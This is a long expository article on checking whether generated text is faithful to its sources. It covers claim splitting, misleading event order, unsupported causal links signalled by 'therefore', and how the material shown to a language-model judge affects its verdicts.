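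Slots can also produce what Dey and Collomosse call a patchwork, in which different documents support different parts of a claim but do not describe the same event. An invented example is the claim that police arrested protesters in Lyon in May. If one article reports arrests at a protest in Lyon in March and another reports a peaceful protest there in May, each slot has a match, but neither article supports the claim. When the models rechecked the evidence against the full claim, they recovered about half of the accuracy lost by using slots.

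No single claim size is always best. *CREDENCE* cites evidence that the best size depends on the model doing the checking. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but could otherwise make no difference or make verification worse. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on the earlier step of deciding which statements need checking. Accuracy was about the same for sentences and single facts, so the study used sentences, which cost much less.

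### True events in a misleading order

A text can mislead through the order of its claims, even if every claim is complete. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a source in which Mike hits Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes to the movies with John. A reordered version reads: "Amy went to movies with John. Mike hit Amy. Mike and Amy broke up."

Each sentence is true, but together they suggest that the outing provoked the violence. Readers tend to assume that events happened in the order told and that earlier ones help explain later ones, even without a "therefore" or "because". If "therefore" were removed from the contractor text, leaving only that the company changed its contractor and complaints rose, the text would still suggest that the change led to the rise.

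People also mislead each other with true statements. *JANUS* (2026) cites research on doing this deliberately, which is called paltering. *RCMN* (2026) collects 2,216 cases from public discourse and concludes that checking whether each claim is true is not enough to identify misleading claims.

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie to test whether checks detect a misleading order of events. They collected 1,303 source texts, about half literary texts and half transcripts of television episodes, each with a summary. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story from it one event at a time. The researchers instructed the model to treat each event as happening after the previous ones and to avoid unnecessary transitional phrases.

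They made four versions of each summary, with difficulty defined by the share of event pairs whose order had changed. For $n$ events, this share is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of inverted pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The Amy story has three pairs of events. The reordered version puts the outing before both the violence and the breakup but leaves those two in their original order, so $D$ is 2/3. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, and the hardest level inverts only three to six of them.

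In a sample of 200 reordered stories, human annotators found that at least 96% at each level had a different meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the same events.

Zheng and colleagues measured performance with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen correct text a higher score than a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50%. The best judge, GPT-4o-mini, took the whole text as input. AlignScore, the best of the older methods that split text, scores sentences separately. FActScore breaks text into single facts and calculates the share that the source supports.

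| Level | Inverted pairs | GPT-4o-mini, whole text | AlignScore, sentences | FActScore, single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% | 68.8 | 56.5 | 50.9 |
| Medium | 55–65% | 66.4 | 56.9 | 51.1 |
| Hard | 30–40% | 63.2 | 56.8 | 50.2 |
| Extreme | 5–15% | 58.6 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | | 64.2 | 56.6 | 50.5 |

Two other sentence-level methods averaged 52 and 56. FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini, so the same model scored almost 14 points higher when given the whole text than when checking single facts.

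A better model would not have helped FActScore much. If a check gives each claim $c_i$ its own verdict $v(c_i)$, the score for a text is

$$F = g\big(v(c_1), v(c_2), \ldots, v(c_n)\big)$$

where $g$ might be the share of claims that pass, the lowest score or, as in HallDetect, the geometric mean. None of these depends on the order of the claims. If two texts contain the same claims in a different order, they must receive the same score. A check that judged every claim perfectly would therefore give all the texts full marks and have an AUC of exactly 50%.

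Sentence-level methods did slightly better, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because sentences are larger units. But these methods may instead have picked up small differences in wording, since GPT-4o-mini wrote all the misleading texts while people wrote the original television summaries. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words and ignores their order, scored 54. AlignScore's results also barely changed with difficulty, whereas the judge's AUC fell by ten points as fewer pairs were inverted.

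The benchmark also includes paraphrases that narrate the same events differently, for example with a flashback, without changing the meaning. The checks scored the originals and paraphrases similarly, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that the checks are robust to changes in narration. But a check that ignores order would also score them similarly.

### DoveScore

To detect reordering, Zheng and colleagues developed DoveScore, which separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl". A language model checks every claim against the source. It then sorts the supported events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the generated text. The score is

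$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of claims that describe events, and $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports. The order score, $S_{EO}$, is one minus the share of inverted pairs.

Suppose the reordered Amy story also describes her as beautiful, as the source does. It then has three event claims and one descriptive claim, all supported. The order score is 1/3, so DoveScore is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5. FActScore would be 1 if every claim were judged correctly.

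DoveScore's average AUC on MontageLie was 65.3%, over 8 points above the best earlier method that splits text and almost 15 above FActScore with the same model. However, it was only about one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, and slightly below it at the hardest level. Its main advantage over GPT-4o-mini is that its two sorted lists show which events are out of order.

These tests are weak evidence about the best current judges. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the judges' prompt was about consistency and did not mention the order of events. A stronger judge with a more specific prompt would probably do better, but two recent studies suggest that some 2026 models still have difficulty putting events in order.

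*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models which of two events in a narrative happened first. When the narrative described the later event first, GPT-6-Luna's accuracy fell from 44% to 28%, and a Gemini model's fell from 45% to 21%. About three quarters of both models' wrong answers on these pairs matched the order of narration.

Accuracy was much higher on the pairs that the models answered. DeepSeek got over 90% of these right, except when the narrative and the prompt's list of events both put the later event first, where it got 74%. Gemini's accuracy fell sharply whenever the list put the later event first, regardless of the order in the narrative. DoveScore also gives its model a list of events to sort. A model that relies on the order of that list may sort the events the same way for both texts, which would hide the reordering.

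*Order Matters* (2026) tested judges on image sequences in which two adjacent images had been swapped. Gemma-4-31B was 69% accurate and Qwen3.6-27B was 54%. Order may be easier to judge in text because text can state dates and use words such as "before".

### Checking the whole text at once

A judge that reads the source and the generated text together can see how sentences relate, so splitting may seem unnecessary. Checking relations between separate claims also takes a lot of work. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, tested this approach on a related task, finding information from the sources that a text leaves out. One of their methods splits the text into $r$ claims and the sources into $m$ claims, then makes

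$$2rm + m(m-1)$$

comparisons. With 30 claims from the text and 100 from the sources, that is 15,900. Each comparison also leaves out the surrounding context, which can lead to mistakes.

A simpler method gives a language model everything in one prompt and asks what is missing. Dejl and colleagues found it surprisingly effective compared with the more complex methods, and it needs the least computation. But its results were less robust, harder to interpret and less detailed.

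A judge that reads the whole document at once can list the problems it finds, but the list doesn't show whether it checked the remaining claims or overlooked them. In the earlier example of a document with 100 claims, the claim-by-claim check flagged 23 for the editor to read. If a judge had returned only a failing score, the editor would have had to read all 100.

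## Why "therefore" passes unexamined

In the contractor text, the generator claims that the company changed its delivery contractor (*p*) and that complaints rose by 25% (*q*). The source entails both, so it also entails "*p* and *q*". But the generator wrote "*p*. Therefore *q*", which also claims that *q* follows from *p*.

"Therefore", "so" and "because" are inferential words. Writers use them to assert that one statement follows from another or explains it, and the relation they assert is a link. With $S$ for the source and $\models$ for "entails":

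$$S \models p \wedge q \qquad \text{but} \qquad S \not\models \text{link}(p, q)$$

The source gives no reason for the rise. The loss of two support staff in April is another possible cause, since a smaller team may have answered customers late. The cause may also be something the source doesn't mention.

Even if splitting leaves "therefore" in place, a check can miss the link. Whether it does depends partly on what the word means.

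### What "therefore" means

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher of language Grice (1975) discussed the sentence "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave." Anyone who says this is committed to the man's bravery following from his being English. But according to Grice, the speaker has strictly said only that the man is English and that he is brave, so the sentence would not, strictly speaking, be false if his bravery didn't follow from his being English. Grice called the link a conventional implicature, meaning that "therefore" conveys it by convention without making it part of what the speaker says.

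If Grice is right, "*p*, therefore *q*" is true whenever "*p* and *q*" is true. A strict entailment check would then be correct to pass the contractor text, even though the text misleads readers.

Others think that a bad link is a more serious fault. Pavese (2017), in *On the meaning of 'therefore'*, gives the example "13 is a number and is, therefore, odd". Both halves are true, but the sentence doesn't sound true. Pavese argues that the sentence presupposes the link between its halves, which means it takes the link for granted, just as "She stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. Presuppositions usually survive when a speaker turns the sentence into a question. "Is Mark an Englishman and, therefore, brave?" still suggests that bravery follows from being English.

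Pavese's definition uses the context $c$, the set of possible situations that fit everything the people in the conversation already assume. Adding *p* keeps only the situations in which *p* is true. "*p*, therefore *q*" has a truth value only if *q* is true in all of those:

$$c \cap [p] \subseteq [q]$$

Here $[p]$ and $[q]$ are the sets of situations in which *p* and *q* are true. If the condition fails, the sentence is neither true nor false. The same sentence can therefore be acceptable in one conversation and not in another. "Mark is a progressive and he is, therefore, from the North" is normally a bad inference, but it is a good one among researchers who know that every progressive in their experiment, including Mark, comes from the North.

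Under this definition, whether the condition holds for the contractor text depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who doesn't know the complaint figures can't work out from the change of contractor that complaints rose, so the condition fails. But for someone who has just read the source and knows that they rose, *q* is true in every remaining situation, so the condition holds whatever *p* is. The same is true for a model that checks the text against the source.

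Vaassen and Sandgren (2021), in *And Therefore*, defend a third view, that the link is part of what the speaker says, so the sentence is false if the link is wrong. They suggest that people disagree about such sentences because they imagine different conversations. If two people are arguing about why oil prices rose, and one says that supply fell and prices therefore rose, "That's false" is a natural way to reject the link. If someone asks whether Mark will hold his own and is told that he is English and therefore brave, "That's false" sounds like a denial that he is brave. All sides rely mostly on philosophers' own judgements about example sentences, which Vaassen and Sandgren suggest testing with surveys.

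On any of these views, a writer who uses "therefore" is committed to the link. The test that Rashkin and colleagues gave their raters catches an unsupported link, because few people would affirm "According to the source, the company changed its contractor and complaints therefore rose." A check that only tests whether the source guarantees the truth of each statement may miss it.

### Causes and reasons to believe

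"Therefore" can introduce an effect or a conclusion. In Vaassen and Sandgren's example, someone says a switch in the hall is on and therefore the office lights are on. The speaker may mean that the switch turned on the lights, which is a causal link between two facts. Or the speaker may be in the hall, unable to see the office, and infer from the switch that the lights must be on, which is an evidential link, where one belief gives a reason for another. "We saw smoke, therefore there is a fire" is a clearer case of an evidential link, because seeing smoke doesn't cause a fire.

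The contractor text fails on both readings. The source doesn't state that the change caused the rise, and nobody could have worked out the rise from the change. "Complaints rose from 120 to 150. Therefore they rose by 25%" is a sound evidential use, because the percentage follows from the counts even though they didn't cause it.

Linguists have labelled this difference in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a large collection of *Wall Street Journal* text annotated for relations between statements. Version 3.0 has one label for causes and another for reasons to believe something. *Adaptive Prompt Learning with Distilled Connective Knowledge for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2023) lists 4,484 causal links and only 159 evidential ones among relations that no connecting word marks. Readers of news can probably expect a causal link unless something suggests otherwise. The proportions may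 differ in analytical reports, or where the writer has used "therefore".

### Three ways to test a link

One obvious repair is to add *p* to the source and test whether the two together entail *q*. This always succeeds in cases like the contractor text, because the source already states *q*:

$$S \models q \quad \Rightarrow \quad S \cup \{p\} \models q$$

The test would also pass "The support team lost two staff. Therefore complaints rose", and even "Complaints rose. Therefore the company changed its contractor." It gives the same result for any *p*.

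A better version of the test removes the sentences that state *q* before adding *p*. For the contractor text, this leaves the change of contractor and the loss of staff. Neither shows that complaints rose, so the test correctly flags the link. But it tests only whether *p* is a reason to believe *q*, and *p* may cause *q* without being a reason to believe it.

Suppose the source also contained the sentence "Complaints rose because the new contractor delivered late." That sentence supports the causal link, but it also states that complaints rose, so the test would remove it and wrongly flag the link as unsupported. The test can also wrongly pass a claim. Suppose the company opens one ticket for each complaint and opened 150 tickets in May. The number of tickets implies that there were 150 complaints, so the test would pass the claim that there were 150 complaints *because* the company opened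 150 tickets, even though the complaints caused the tickets.

It is also difficult to remove the rise in complaints from the source completely. If one mention remains in a long source, perhaps in a table or a caption, the test passes everything again. And if the check uses the looser definition of entailment, a model may rate the rise as likely enough because there is a new contractor.

The remaining repair is to write the link as a separate claim, such as "The change of contractor led to the rise in complaints", and check it against the full source. The table compares the three repairs, assuming that the model makes no mistakes and accepts a causal link only if the source states it.

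| Source | Text | Correct verdict | Add *p* | Remove *q*, add *p* | Check the link as a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The company changed its contractor. Therefore complaints rose. | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Also states that the new contractor's late deliveries caused the rise | Same as above | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Also states that the company opens one ticket per complaint and opened 150 in May | There were 150 complaints in May because the company opened 150 tickets. | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
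| Original | Complaints rose from 120 to 150. Therefore they rose by 25%. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass if the claim is "follows from", flag if it is "was caused by" |

Only the last repair can give the right verdict in all four cases, but it needs an extractor that records the link and its correct type, and a judge that doesn't accept a plausible link in place of a stated one. The VeriFact study found that extractors often leave links out.

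Judges' instructions don't always make clear whether to check the inference that "therefore" signals. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints a prompt for a "strict faithfulness evaluator" that rejects sentences with unsupported inferences. Under the same prompt, only factual content matters, and a sentence consisting only of a connective such as "In summary" should pass. That exception doesn't cover "Therefore complaints rose by 25%", which contains more than a connective, but a judge could still treat "therefore" as a matter of style, much as Grice's view would suggest. The judge also receives one sentence at a time, without the sentence that "therefore" refers back to.

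A prompt in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) draws attention to links. Its sample answer marks an error where A causes B in the source but results from B in the summary. A link that contradicts the source, like this one, should be easier to spot than a link that is missing from the source.

Language models are sensitive to inferential words. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested whether 17 models could use connectives to draw conclusions about unfamiliar things. On contingency connectives, which express relations such as cause and reason, 13 of the models scored at least five percentage points above chance. Recognizing that a word asserts a cause is easier than deciding whether a source supports the causal claim.

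An experiment in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024) shows that models can get that decision badly wrong. "I was so happy that I cried" means that happiness caused the tears. Without "so", it becomes "I was happy that I cried", which means the speaker was pleased about crying. The first sentence doesn't entail the second, but the models almost always answered that it did, so their accuracy was below 10%. They scored about 90% on sentences such as "I was so happy that I was freed", which does entail the version without "so". The models were apparently answering "entailment" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. A link claim about the contractor and the complaints also reuses the source's words. These models are now old, and newer ones may have a weaker bias.

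*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, 2026) tested how well eight models could verify 17 causal claims about medicine using the scientific literature. The models recognised most of the supported claims but were often poor at rejecting unsupported ones. The study is small, and the models had to find the evidence themselves, so their errors may differ from those of a judge that is given the source.

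### Searching for inferential words

A program can find every "therefore" in a document almost instantly, without using a model. In the contractor text, it would flag the second sentence, which contains the unsupported link. An editor could then look for the cause in the source. The program could also require every sentence with a causal word to cite a source sentence that states a cause.

An inferential word alone doesn't show whether the link is sound. A search for such words would flag "Therefore they rose by 25%", which is correct. It would also flag "so" in phrases like "so far" and "so many", and it would miss causal claims that use verbs like "drove" and "boosted" without a connective.

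It is hard even to make a complete list of words like "therefore". *Anaphora and Discourse Structure*, by Webber, Joshi and colleagues, describes an attempt by the linguist Alistair Knott to collect cue phrases, the words and phrases that signal how one statement relates to another. Knott counted a phrase if its clause seemed incomplete without the preceding text but complete once he removed the phrase. He found about 200 in 226 pages, and the list was not exhaustive. Many cue phrases mark time or contrast, so a list of inferential words would be shorter, but it would also be incomplete.

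Many inferences are not marked by a word such as "therefore", so a word search would miss them. Webber and colleagues give the example "You shouldn't trust John. He never returns what he borrows." Readers take the second sentence as the reason for the first only because it comes next. *An Analysis of Sentential Neighbors in Implicit Discourse Relation Prediction* (2024) counts 15,604 unmarked relations in version 2.0 of the Penn Discourse Treebank, which covers about a million words. These include relations of time, contrast and elaboration as well as cause, but the 4,643 causal and evidential links counted in version 3.0 show that unmarked reasons are common too. A word search would also miss the reordered MontageLie stories, which mislead only through the order of events.

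A list of inferential words such as "therefore" is useful for choosing sentences that need a closer look, but a document that uses none of them can still contain unsupported links between claims.

### Link errors in summaries

Researchers began counting these errors before large language models wrote most summaries. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had people label the errors in 2,250 summaries by type. One type, the "discourse link error", covers statements connected in the wrong time order or by the wrong relation, such as a false cause. In their example, the source says scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola, identify possible vaccines and then show successful trials, but the summary puts the trials before the sequencing.

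The length of a summary limits which errors it can contain. In FRANK, 1,000 summaries came from a dataset with one sentence per summary, and the annotators found no discourse errors in them. The other 1,250 averaged about three sentences. In these longer summaries, discourse errors made up a larger share of the two newest models' mistakes than of the three older models' mistakes.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested what each automatic check was detecting by measuring how closely its scores matched human judgements, then leaving out one group of errors and measuring again. If the match got worse, the check had probably been detecting that group. FactCC, an entailment model that checks whole sentences, had almost no correlation with discourse errors. DAE, which tests entailment for grammatical relations between words, did best. But discourse errors also included pronouns with wrong or missing referents,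 so the result doesn't show how well either model detected wrong links between statements alone.

FactCC was trained on artificial errors, including swapped pronouns, and Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that training needed more varied ones. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) follows this approach by prompting a language model to insert several kinds of error into summaries, including linking errors. FRANK is still in use. For example, *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) uses it to test language models as critics.

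Language models also make inferences without showing them. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examines conversation summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, two models from 2023. In one conversation, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton a daughter. This is plausible, but "honey" could also refer to a partner.

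Ferracane and colleagues named this type of error "Circumstantial Inference", meaning that the conversation contains only indirect evidence for a statement. It made up about 38% of the errors by the two language models, but only 1% of those by BART, an older summarisation model. The newer models made fewer basic mistakes, so a larger share of their errors were reasonable guesses presented as facts.

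These sentences usually contain no "therefore" for a word search to find, because the generator writes the conclusion and leaves out the reasoning. Unlike the contractor link, the conclusion is a separate claim that a check can test. But two older checks based on entailment models had balanced accuracies of 47% and 50% on the language models' summaries, no better than guessing. ChatGPT reached 60–62% when the prompt asked only whether the summary was consistent with the conversation, and 68–70% with a separate prompt for each type of error, including one that defined circumstantial inference.

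Those scores cover all types of error, but Ferracane and colleagues report that the separate prompts clearly improved detection of circumstantial inferences. This suggests that some judges miss inferences because their prompts don't tell them to look for any. Even so, a judge that scores 70% still misses many errors.

### Missing reasoning in research reports

Long reports give a model more opportunities to connect facts. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) studies "Deep Research" reports, for which a language model collects web sources and writes a structured analysis. It is meant to measure whether a reader can follow and verify the reasoning, and leaves factual accuracy to other benchmarks.

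Some of their criteria come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of an argument. Applied to the contractor text, its parts could be:

| Part | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The change of contractor caused the rise in complaints. |
| Grounds | The evidence | The company changed its contractor on 3 May, and complaints rose that month. |
| Warrant | Why the evidence supports the conclusion | New contractors often deliver late in their first weeks. |
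| Qualifier | How strong the conclusion is | Probably |
| Rebuttal | What would defeat it | The loss of support staff caused the rise. |

The generator wrote the claim and the grounds, and "therefore" took the place of the warrant. The source doesn't contain a warrant either.

Three of ReportLogic's eight criteria use Toulmin's model to assess whether the evidence is sufficient and relevant, whether warrants are explicit and causal language is appropriate, and whether conclusions have suitable qualifiers and counterpoints. The other five cover the report's organisation and consistency, and how well each point leads to the next.

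Three trained annotators compared pairs of reports on the same question and chose the better one, or a tie, under each criterion and overall. For each pair, a language model turned the general criteria into specific questions with examples. The annotators' agreement on the overall choice, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), rose from 0.37 without criteria to 0.67 with general ones and 0.71 with specific ones. On warrants alone, it was 0.73 with either general or specific criteria. People can therefore agree fairly well on whether a report explains its reasoning if someone tells them what to look for.

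Zhao and colleagues then tested how often judges chose the same report as the annotators. A judge got credit only if it gave the right answer in both orders of presentation, since judges sometimes favour whichever report comes first. LogicJudge is a model they trained for this task.

| Judge | Research benchmarks | Zhihu questions | Quora questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
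| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| o3 | 63.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.1% | 56.7% | 51.7% |

LogicJudge did best on all three sets, but not by much. The research set has only 102 pairs, and LogicJudge beat Qwen3-Max there by one pair. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's "thinking" version fell to 41.9% on the Zhihu questions. These figures measure agreement on which report is better overall, so a judge could score well by noticing poor organisation and still miss most unsupported links.

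Zhao and colleagues read reports that often lost these comparisons and found that missing warrants were a recurring problem. One report, on the market for devices that break open cells, stated that growth in the biomedical industry had driven demand, but didn't explain which laboratory work was growing or why that work needed more of these devices. Another advised someone on whether to leave a job for a fully funded PhD at Princeton. It described the financial risks and then the career benefits, and used "therefore, in the long run" to reach a conclusion without weighing one against the other. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

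Adding an explanation can make a report more logical but less well supported. For the market report, Zhao and colleagues suggest giving the complete chain from industry growth to more samples, a shortage of capacity and new purchases. This improves the report if the sources contain that chain, but if the generator invents it, the report may do better on the warrant criterion while adding several unsupported claims. The same would happen if the contractor text gained a sentence saying that new contractors often deliver late. A report can therefore pass a check for explicit reasoning and fail a check for support, or the reverse.

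Zhao and colleagues also tested judges on altered versions of reports, using a sample of 300. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro damaged a single aspect of a report, for example by removing a warrant from a causal argument, and two people checked that the rest was intact. The judge then compared the damaged report with the original. The alteration counted as successful if the judge preferred the damaged report on that aspect or called a tie.

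DeepSeek-V3 missed the damage most often, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max missed it much less often. OpenAI's o3, a model built for reasoning, did relatively badly at detecting missing warrants and gaps between neighbouring sentences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tended to fill in the missing steps itself and then judge the argument as if they were there.

This would be a serious weakness in an entailment check, because the support would come from the judge's own knowledge instead of the source. A judge that knows new contractors often deliver late could supply that fact, find the contractor link reasonable and pass it. But the test recorded only verdicts, so it can't confirm that this is why o3 missed the gaps. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers and did better, so reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the problem. When o3 did notice the damage, it was the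 best of the judges at lowering only the relevant score.

Another test changed the presentation of a report without changing its content. One version rewrote existing arguments in "because... therefore" form without adding evidence or intermediate steps. Others added headings, relabelled statements as evidence or repeated points in different words. A good judge should not prefer any of these versions to the original, but lengthening the report often made judges prefer it. If "because" and "therefore" also influence judges, they could make an argument look stronger when they should prompt a closer check.

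### When a summary may draw a conclusion

A check that rejected anything the source doesn't state outright would avoid all these problems, but it would also reject some of the most useful sentences in a good summary. Zeweniuk, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Beyond Paraphrasing*, argue that summarisation models should reason more. They examined 45 summaries written by people and classified each short span as a paraphrase, a generalisation or a conclusion. They define a conclusion as a span that adds something the source entails but doesn't mention. For example, a source reports that investigators are trying to piece together what led to two brothers' deaths, and the summary states that mystery surrounds the deaths.

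Conclusions made up 10–16% of the spans, depending on the dataset, and generalisations another 13–20%. Zeweniuk and colleagues then measured how often models' summaries contained the same information as the human ones. GPT-4o mini matched 54% of the paraphrases but only 31% of the conclusions. The researchers take this as a sign that models avoid reasoning or use it badly, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule out the possibility that models draw different conclusions from the ones people draw.

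Their argument is compatible with checking for support, because their definition already requires the source to entail every conclusion. The 25% rise meets that requirement, although the source never gives a percentage, but the contractor link doesn't. In practice, however, a judge strict enough to reject the link may also reject the percentage.

It helps to distinguish evidential links from causal ones. An evidential conclusion is legitimate if it follows from premises in the source, with no more than ordinary background knowledge added. A writer can do arithmetic, combine two dates or apply a rule from the source. If the source included the rule that complaints always rise after a change of contractor, a writer who knew only about the change could conclude that complaints would rise.

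A causal conclusion needs more than evidence that two events happened together, because that can happen for many reasons. A source can support one by stating the cause. It can also do so without naming the cause, for example if the company had assigned customers at random to the old and new contractors and only the new contractor's customers complained more. Otherwise, the writer should leave the question open. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a careful answer in such cases acknowledges that the evidence is insufficient, names specific factors that could mislead, such as another cause, and proposes ways to find out more.

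Adding "may" is not enough. "The change of contractor may have led to the rise" is hard to fault, since almost anything may have led to it. But the sentence leaves out the other possible cause in the source, so a reader would still blame the contractor.

How strict to be also depends on what happens if the inference is wrong. Ferracane and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer a family relationship in a casual conversation, but see more danger in inferring from a discussion of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes. For the company, a wrong inference could mean dropping a good contractor while the support team stays short of staff. A better version of the text would be:

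> Complaints rose by 25%, from 120 in April to 150 in May. The company changed its delivery contractor on 3 May, and the support team had lost two of its ten staff in April. The figures do not show whether either change caused the rise. Sorting the complaints by subject would help answer that.

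## What the judge is shown

A judge can compare the contractor text with the complaint figures only if the builder of the check supplies those figures. Some builders give the judge only the generated text. Others give it the wrong document, or the right one among many others. Sometimes the right document contains a mistake.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work at the company Hosho, measured how much it matters what the judge is shown. Across seven public benchmarks, they kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied only the material they showed it. They ran most of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The most expensive of the three judges costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

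In one example, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The generator receives three retrieved passages and answers that they don't contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

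### No source

Without a source, a judge has to give the same claim the same verdict whatever the source contains. Suppose a test includes every claim twice, once with a source that supports it and once with a source that doesn't. If the judge flags a share $q$ of the claims, its sensitivity is $q$ and its specificity is $1-q$, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = 0.5$$

A more capable model would score the same. Real benchmarks don't pair claims like this, and their unsupported claims are often implausible, so a judge can beat chance by guessing which claims are true. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats judging truth without a source as a task of its own. To check whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, for example, a program examines signals inside a language model, such as its output probabilities. This may help when no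 source exists, but it estimates whether a claim is true instead of whether a given source supports it.

Kumar and colleagues tested the three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each dataset. The judges' balanced accuracies were 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Providing the source improved results on all eleven datasets and reduced false alarms on supported claims from 43% to 15%. The best judge without the source scored almost 0.19 below the worst judge with it, so using a better model did not make up for the missing source.

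Showing the judge the source didn't always help this much. On long-document summaries from another benchmark, HaluEval, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge couldn't make good use of so much text. In translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the judge found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower when it could see the English.

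Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down 83 predictions, each with a numerical threshold. They tested 81, of which 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The large gap on LLM-AggreFact was among the successes. Most of the failures came from trying to predict exact effects from a theory of control systems. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when the predictions were written.

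When a judge has no source, showing it the user's question can change its verdicts. On question answering, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it was given the question and the answer, but 20% when it was given the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and grade the given answers against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

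### The wrong source

A retrieval system may return a document about a different company, or a program may attach last year's report. A judge that compares the contractor text with either document should find no support for the rise from 120 to 150. That verdict is correct for the document the judge was given, but the editor learns nothing about the text from it.

Kumar and colleagues simulated this by giving the judge the source for a different question. They used answers from RAGTruth and counted how many of the human-marked errors the judge found and how many errors it reported in answers that had none.

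| Source | Errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Source for another question | 76% | 20.9 |
| Correct source | 92% | 7.5 |

The complaint counts are high partly because the researchers ran the judge three times and pooled everything it reported. With the wrong source, the judge produced more complaints overall, and some of them matched real errors by chance. Measured only by the share of errors found, the wrong source would appear to have helped.

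These percentages are less certain than the LLM-AggreFact scores. A small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error, whereas the LLM-AggreFact scores come directly from human labels. On a larger RAGTruth sample, a stricter method based on quoted text counted the judge as catching 95% of the errors even without the source, and showing it the source did not improve the result.

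*LLMpedia* (2026) warns that a judge without an explicit rule may treat a claim as contradicted when the evidence merely doesn't mention it, so its prompt requires the verdict "insufficient" in that case. If the judge marks nearly every claim in a document as insufficient, the builder should first check whether the judge received the right source.

A correct document can also be the wrong source for checking a claim. Many evaluation datasets include a reference summary that a person wrote from the same article. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge this summary as well as the article when checking 632 sentences from the news summaries in FRANK.

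| Judge sees the summary and | Incorrect sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| the reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| the article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| the article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Showing the judge the reference summary as well as the article more than doubled its false alarms. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a correct sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. The judge seems to have compared the summary with the reference and relied less on the article, although the experiment measured only its verdicts. Two repeat runs gave almost the same scores.

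On HaluEval, where each question has one correct answer, adding that answer to the source raised the judge's balanced accuracy by about 0.05. A reference answer is therefore useful evidence when any other answer would be wrong, but not when it is one of many acceptable texts.

### The right source among others

Retrieval systems often return several documents, only some of them relevant. Irrelevant documents did much less harm than a wrong source. The judge found 92% of the marked errors with the correct source alone, and 90%, 89% and 87% when Kumar and colleagues added two, five and ten unrelated documents.

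They also tried showing the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim in 166 RAGTruth answers, which together made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors with this extract and 92.7% with the whole source, so it kept 98% of its recall (the share of errors found). False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the prediction did not meet its threshold.

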